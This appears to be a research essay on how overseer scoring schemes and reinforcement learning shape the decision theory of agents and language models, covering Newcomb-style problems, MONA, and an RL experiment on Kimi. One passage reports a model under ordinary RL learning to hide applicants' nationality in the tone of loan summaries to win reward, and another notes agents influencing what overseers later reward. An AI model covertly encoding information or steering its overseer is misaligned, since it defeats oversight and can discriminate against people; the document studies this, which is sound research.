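*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that EDT can be extended to several steps in two ways. An agent may treat only its next action as evidence, or its entire future policy. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it before the agent perhaps meets a kitten. An agent that treats its policy as evidence notes that it would refuse to pet the kitten, concludes that it probably has no parasite, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor. CDT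 has only one extension, because it never treats the agent's own actions as evidence. A designer could therefore give both agent and overseer EDT and still have them use different versions of it.

In another example, the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing. Agents that follow either version of EDT decline to look, because they know they would take both boxes afterward. A CDT agent is indifferent. An overseer who wants the agent to take one box must therefore score the decision to look as well as the final choice.

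When an agent acts over many steps, the effects of its actions can also enter its total score under action-based scoring, even if the overseer judges each step without looking at results. An agent that adds up its scores can use an early action to change what the overseer will see or reward later.

### Scores in current training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, closed this leak for a different reason: to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by doing something its designers would not want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximize only the score for its current step, which includes the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. That judgment must not draw on what happened afterwards. They name Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim.

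One of their experiments compares the two kinds of scoring. A language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more warmly for some applicants than for others. It did not do this under MONA. The encoding returned when the researchers based the approval on results, by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using the outcome as the summary's score. Switching from judging actions to judging results can therefore change what a trained model does, although the task was not a Newcomb-like problem.

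Farquhar and colleagues also illustrate a drawback of scoring actions in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer relying on foresight would have given it a low score. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

Oesterheld's paper does not discuss language models, but its distinction applies to them if they try to maximize their scores. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its scoring is action-based because it is given only the answer, not the consequences. Any decision theory implicit in its scores probably comes from the people whose ratings it was trained to predict. EDT and CDT give the same recommendations when the score comes from testing a program alone in a sandbox. Such scores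 look outcome-based, but what the agent wrote causes the program to pass or fail.

The difference would matter if several copies of a model each wrote part of a program and all received the same score from a test of the whole. Each copy's choice would be evidence about the others' work, and the score would depend on how the combined program actually performed, so the agent's own decision theory would determine its choices. If a reward model graded each part without seeing the rest, the decision theory implicit in its grades would determine them instead.

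In a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues, which Farquhar and colleagues contrast with their own, overseers see a simulation of what an answer would lead to. This resembles hindsight, but the overseer learns nothing new about the real world, so the scoring is still action-based and the simulator determines which decision theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a simulator would produce EDT's scores if it filled the closed box according to the agent's actual choice, and CDT's if it filled the box by a coin toss.

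## Which decision theory reward training produces

Oesterheld's proof assumes an agent that already has a model of the world, already follows EDT or CDT, and takes whichever action it expects to score highest. Reinforcement learning instead starts with a system that acts at random or imitates the text it has read, and makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes the resulting system.

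Reward training may not produce any decision theory. The training procedure uses the score to adjust a network's weights, but nothing forces the network to predict the score or aim at it. A network that earned high scores by writing working code may aim at working code, at pleasing users, or at nothing definite. The proof would not apply to such a network, because it would have no expected score to maximize under either theory.

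This objection matters less for value-based algorithms, which store an estimate of the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate, so they aim at reward by construction. It matters more for language models, which developers usually train with policy-gradient methods that directly raise the probability of outputs that scored well. We can still work out which choices this training favors in a Newcomb-like problem without knowing what the network aims at. Finding out how the network then behaves in other situations requires experiments.

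### Repeating what has worked

In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a very simple learner. When it faces a Newcomb-like problem, it takes whatever action has been followed by high rewards in past problems of similar structure. This rule is often called the law of effect, and he shows that it leads to EDT. He calls the proof trivial but notes that people often find the result surprising.

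Suppose an agent has faced the 90% accurate predictor a thousand times and has taken one box in half of the rounds. It will have earned about $900,000 on average in its one-box rounds and about $101,000 in its two-box rounds. These averages are estimates of E[U | a], the quantity that EDT maximizes. A causal decision theorist would want to know how much a second box would have added in the one-box rounds, but the agent can't observe the result of an action it didn't take. It learns from the rewards it did receive, and these favor taking one box.

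### Learners that value single actions

Three years later, Oesterheld co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which seems to show the opposite. It studies value-based learners whose rewards depend directly on their policy as well as on the action they take. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may perform better. But if the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut them off. The daily trial could not reveal this problem, because it comes from the policy and not from any one day's driving.

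Their version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The closed box holds 10 or nothing, and the open box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes only the closed box, but not which choice the agent will actually make, so it puts 10 in the closed box with probability p.

| Probability of taking one box, p | Average reward for taking one box | Average reward for taking both | Average reward of the policy |
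|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If an agent takes one box with probability p, its average reward is 10p when it takes one box, 10p + 5 when it takes both, and 5 + 5p overall. The best policy is therefore always to take one box. But at every value of p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. An agent that always takes one box and then tries both as an experiment will get 15 instead of 10, and will conclude that it has been making a mistake.

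Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, because an agent known to do so would get 15 for taking both boxes and only 10 for taking one. Always taking both boxes passes, because an agent known to do so would get nothing for taking one. No other policy passes. Their main theorem concerns learners that take the action with the highest estimated value with a probability approaching 1, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the learner can therefore converge only to always taking both boxes, which earns 5.

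Ratifiability comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects still look best after it is made. This requirement is still disputed, but a ratifiable policy is not always bad. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveler must choose between Damascus and Aleppo while Death, who can predict the traveler's policy, waits in the city the traveler is more likely to choose. The only strongly ratifiable policy, a fair coin toss, is also the best one. Some standard learners never converge to any policy in this problem because they always give most of the probability to a single action.

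The theorem also has an exception for learners that stop exploring. If the agent tries taking both boxes only a few times, its estimate of that action's value can stay too low forever. Bell and colleagues show that the final policy then only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. But an agent that learns to take one box this way is right only by luck, since it could get stuck on a worse action for the same reason.

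### Where the two results part

The results are compatible because the two learners assign values to different things. Bell and colleagues explain that the 2018 note belongs to a line of work in which the learner assigns values to policies, or more generally to whatever the agent chooses. Such a learner assigns 10 to "always take one box" and 5 to "always take both", so it picks the first. A learner that follows some policy and compares the actions within it assigns 10p to taking one box and 10p + 5 to taking both.

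The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's act with some fixed accuracy. The closed box is then full more often when the agent takes one box, even if the agent's policy never changes, so an ordinary value-based learner will come to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can draw random numbers that nobody else can foresee, but anyone with the source code can work out or estimate the probability of each action.

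A real predictor may foresee the actual choice only some of the time. Suppose it does so with probability r and otherwise fills the closed box with probability p, regardless of the choice. Taking one box then pays 10r + 10(1 − r)p on average, and taking both pays 5 + 10(1 − r)p. The learner does better with one box if r is above 50%, whatever p is. With Newcomb's usual prizes, the threshold is 0.1%.

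Calling the action-valuing learner a CDT agent is partly a choice of terminology, because it could also be described as following EDT with full knowledge of its own policy. If the predictor responds only to the policy, the act gives someone who knows the policy no further evidence about what is in the box. E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] are then equal, and both favor taking two boxes.

A designer who wants one-boxing could build an agent that evaluates whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, on a Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The agent calculates the expected reward of each policy on a list, including random ones, and follows the best. It takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is the correct threshold for those prizes.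 But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its success seems to come from comparing policies, not from the worst-case reasoning in the paper's title.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also arrive at EDT, but by a different argument. They argue that standard reinforcement learning wrongly treats the agent's policy as outside the world. Their idealized agents are uncertain about both their own actions and everything else, and predict both. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

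Meulemans and colleagues trace ordinary reinforcement learning to the law of effect, the same rule from which Oesterheld derived EDT. The decision theory evidently depends both on this rule and on what the agent counts as "what worked."

### Predictions that nobody tests

A more direct way to build an EDT agent out of a language model is to train the model to predict the utility that follows each action, then have the agent take the action with the highest predicted utility. This agent maximizes E[U | a], much like an agent whose EDT overseer scores only the action. The difficulty is getting good predictions for actions the agent does not take.

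Decision theorists illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent's model correctly predicts that taking the five yields $5 but wrongly predicts that taking the ten yields nothing. The agent takes the five, receives $5 as predicted, and does the same next time. Because it never takes the ten, it never observes that its prediction about the ten is wrong.

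The standard remedy is to have the agent occasionally pick an action at random, so that it tries them all. This corrects the absurd prediction about the two bills, but it also changes what the agent learns in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor knows how often the agent experiments but not when, taking the second box always adds money in the experiments. The agent therefore loses its evidence for one-boxing and gradually shifts toward taking both boxes.

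Learning from other people's choices avoids the need to experiment but can mislead in a different way. Sick people go to the doctor and healthy people mostly don't, so a model trained on their records will predict better health for those who stay at home. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ill might then stay at home because of that prediction. This would be a mistake, because the people in the records knew how they felt and chose accordingly, while the agent's choice doesn't reflect its health.

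Treating illness and the choice as independent corrects the prediction, and in this case gives E[U | do(a)]. A supporter of EDT can accept this correction too, because for this agent the two really are independent. So we can't tell from success on a problem like this which theory an agent follows.

### A language model trained against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The model played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself that had read the same prompt. In most of the games, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

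The 32 prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "defect". In one, two market vendors must each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. At every training step the model answered each prompt 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. After 70 steps the training had converged on defection.

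Bell and colleagues did not analyze policy-gradient methods like this one, but we can derive the direction of training for this game. Suppose the model cooperates at rate x and the group is large.

- An answer that cooperates scores x × 1 + (1 − x) × (−1) = 2x − 1.
- An answer that defects scores x × 2 + (1 − x) × 0 = 2x.
- The group's average is x(2x − 1) + (1 − x)2x = x.

When the cooperation rate is x, cooperation scores 1 − x below the average and defection scores x above it. At a rate of 90%, for example, cooperators score 0.8 and defectors 1.8, against an average of 0.9. Updates therefore favor defection on average at every rate between 0 and 1. As x falls, the average score falls from nearly 1 toward 0.

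One online commenter thought a training method that lowers its own average score must be broken, and compared the result to brain damage. Others replied that the method improves the policy against the copies as they currently are. The final model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so comparing them never shows what would happen if every copy changed together.

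Unsurprisingly, then, the model learned to defect. More interestingly, its stated views also changed. Across 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The researchers also used a 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues, which includes 130 questions about attitudes to EDT and CDT. The model switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports on 24 of these questions, and switched the other way on 2. Only 3 of the 24 were Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract, so the model had not simply memorized a move in one game.

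The shift was far from complete. One benchmark question mentions that users of the forum LessWrong overwhelmingly favored one-boxing in a survey, then asks which theory the model agrees with more. The share of answers for CDT rose from 11.8% to only 25.4%. The original model's answers against CDT mostly favored functional decision theory or a close relative, not EDT.

The researchers claim only that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror this one so closely. More ordinary multi-agent training may push toward CDT more weakly and more noisily, although there may be much more of it. Other training might easily override the effect, and the researchers have no good estimate of its size in practice.

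There is also some evidence that the effect is small in current products. Stronger models have so far favored CDT less, and one of the benchmark's developers took this as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of this kind of training. It is also unclear how much a model's stated view indicates about its behavior. Another commenter suggested that models name the theory they expect the questioner to favor. That might explain a model's initial answer, but not why training on market stalls would change it.

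### What a different overseer would reward

In the Kimi experiment, the scoring was outcome-based because the score depended on what the other copies did. The experiment did not test what would happen if an overseer scored the choice alone, so what follows about that case is an inference from Oesterheld's proof.

An overseer that follows EDT and is certain that copies choose alike would give a reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the model cooperates at rate x, the average reward is x, so cooperation earns 1 − x more than the average and defection earns x less. Each update would favor cooperation, and the average would rise toward 1. A CDT overseer would always give 1 more for defecting, which would train the model to defect.

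Under this kind of scoring, the reward for each action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner does not face a Newcomb-like problem. Training would push toward the same choice whether the learner assigned values to actions or to policies, and whether or not the network aimed for a high score. So Oesterheld's conclusion about action-based scoring may hold for the behavior that training rewards, even if his assumption about the agent's goal is wrong.

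As in Hofstadter's game, the EDT overseer would also have to believe that the correlation is strong enough, which here means a chance above 75% that two copies make the same choice. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* makes a related point about the model itself in a footnote. If the model thinks that every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, its choice has only a two-thirds chance of matching its copy's, and EDT recommends defection. EDT also recommends defection if the model knows its exact rate, because its choice is then no evidence about its copy's.

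The same holds for an overseer, which could easily measure the cooperation rate x during training. Once it knew x, even an EDT overseer would give a reward of 2x − 1 for cooperating and 2x for defecting, the same rewards that trained Kimi to defect. To reward cooperation, the designer would have to hide x from the overseer or have the overseer score the policy of cooperating instead of the single act.
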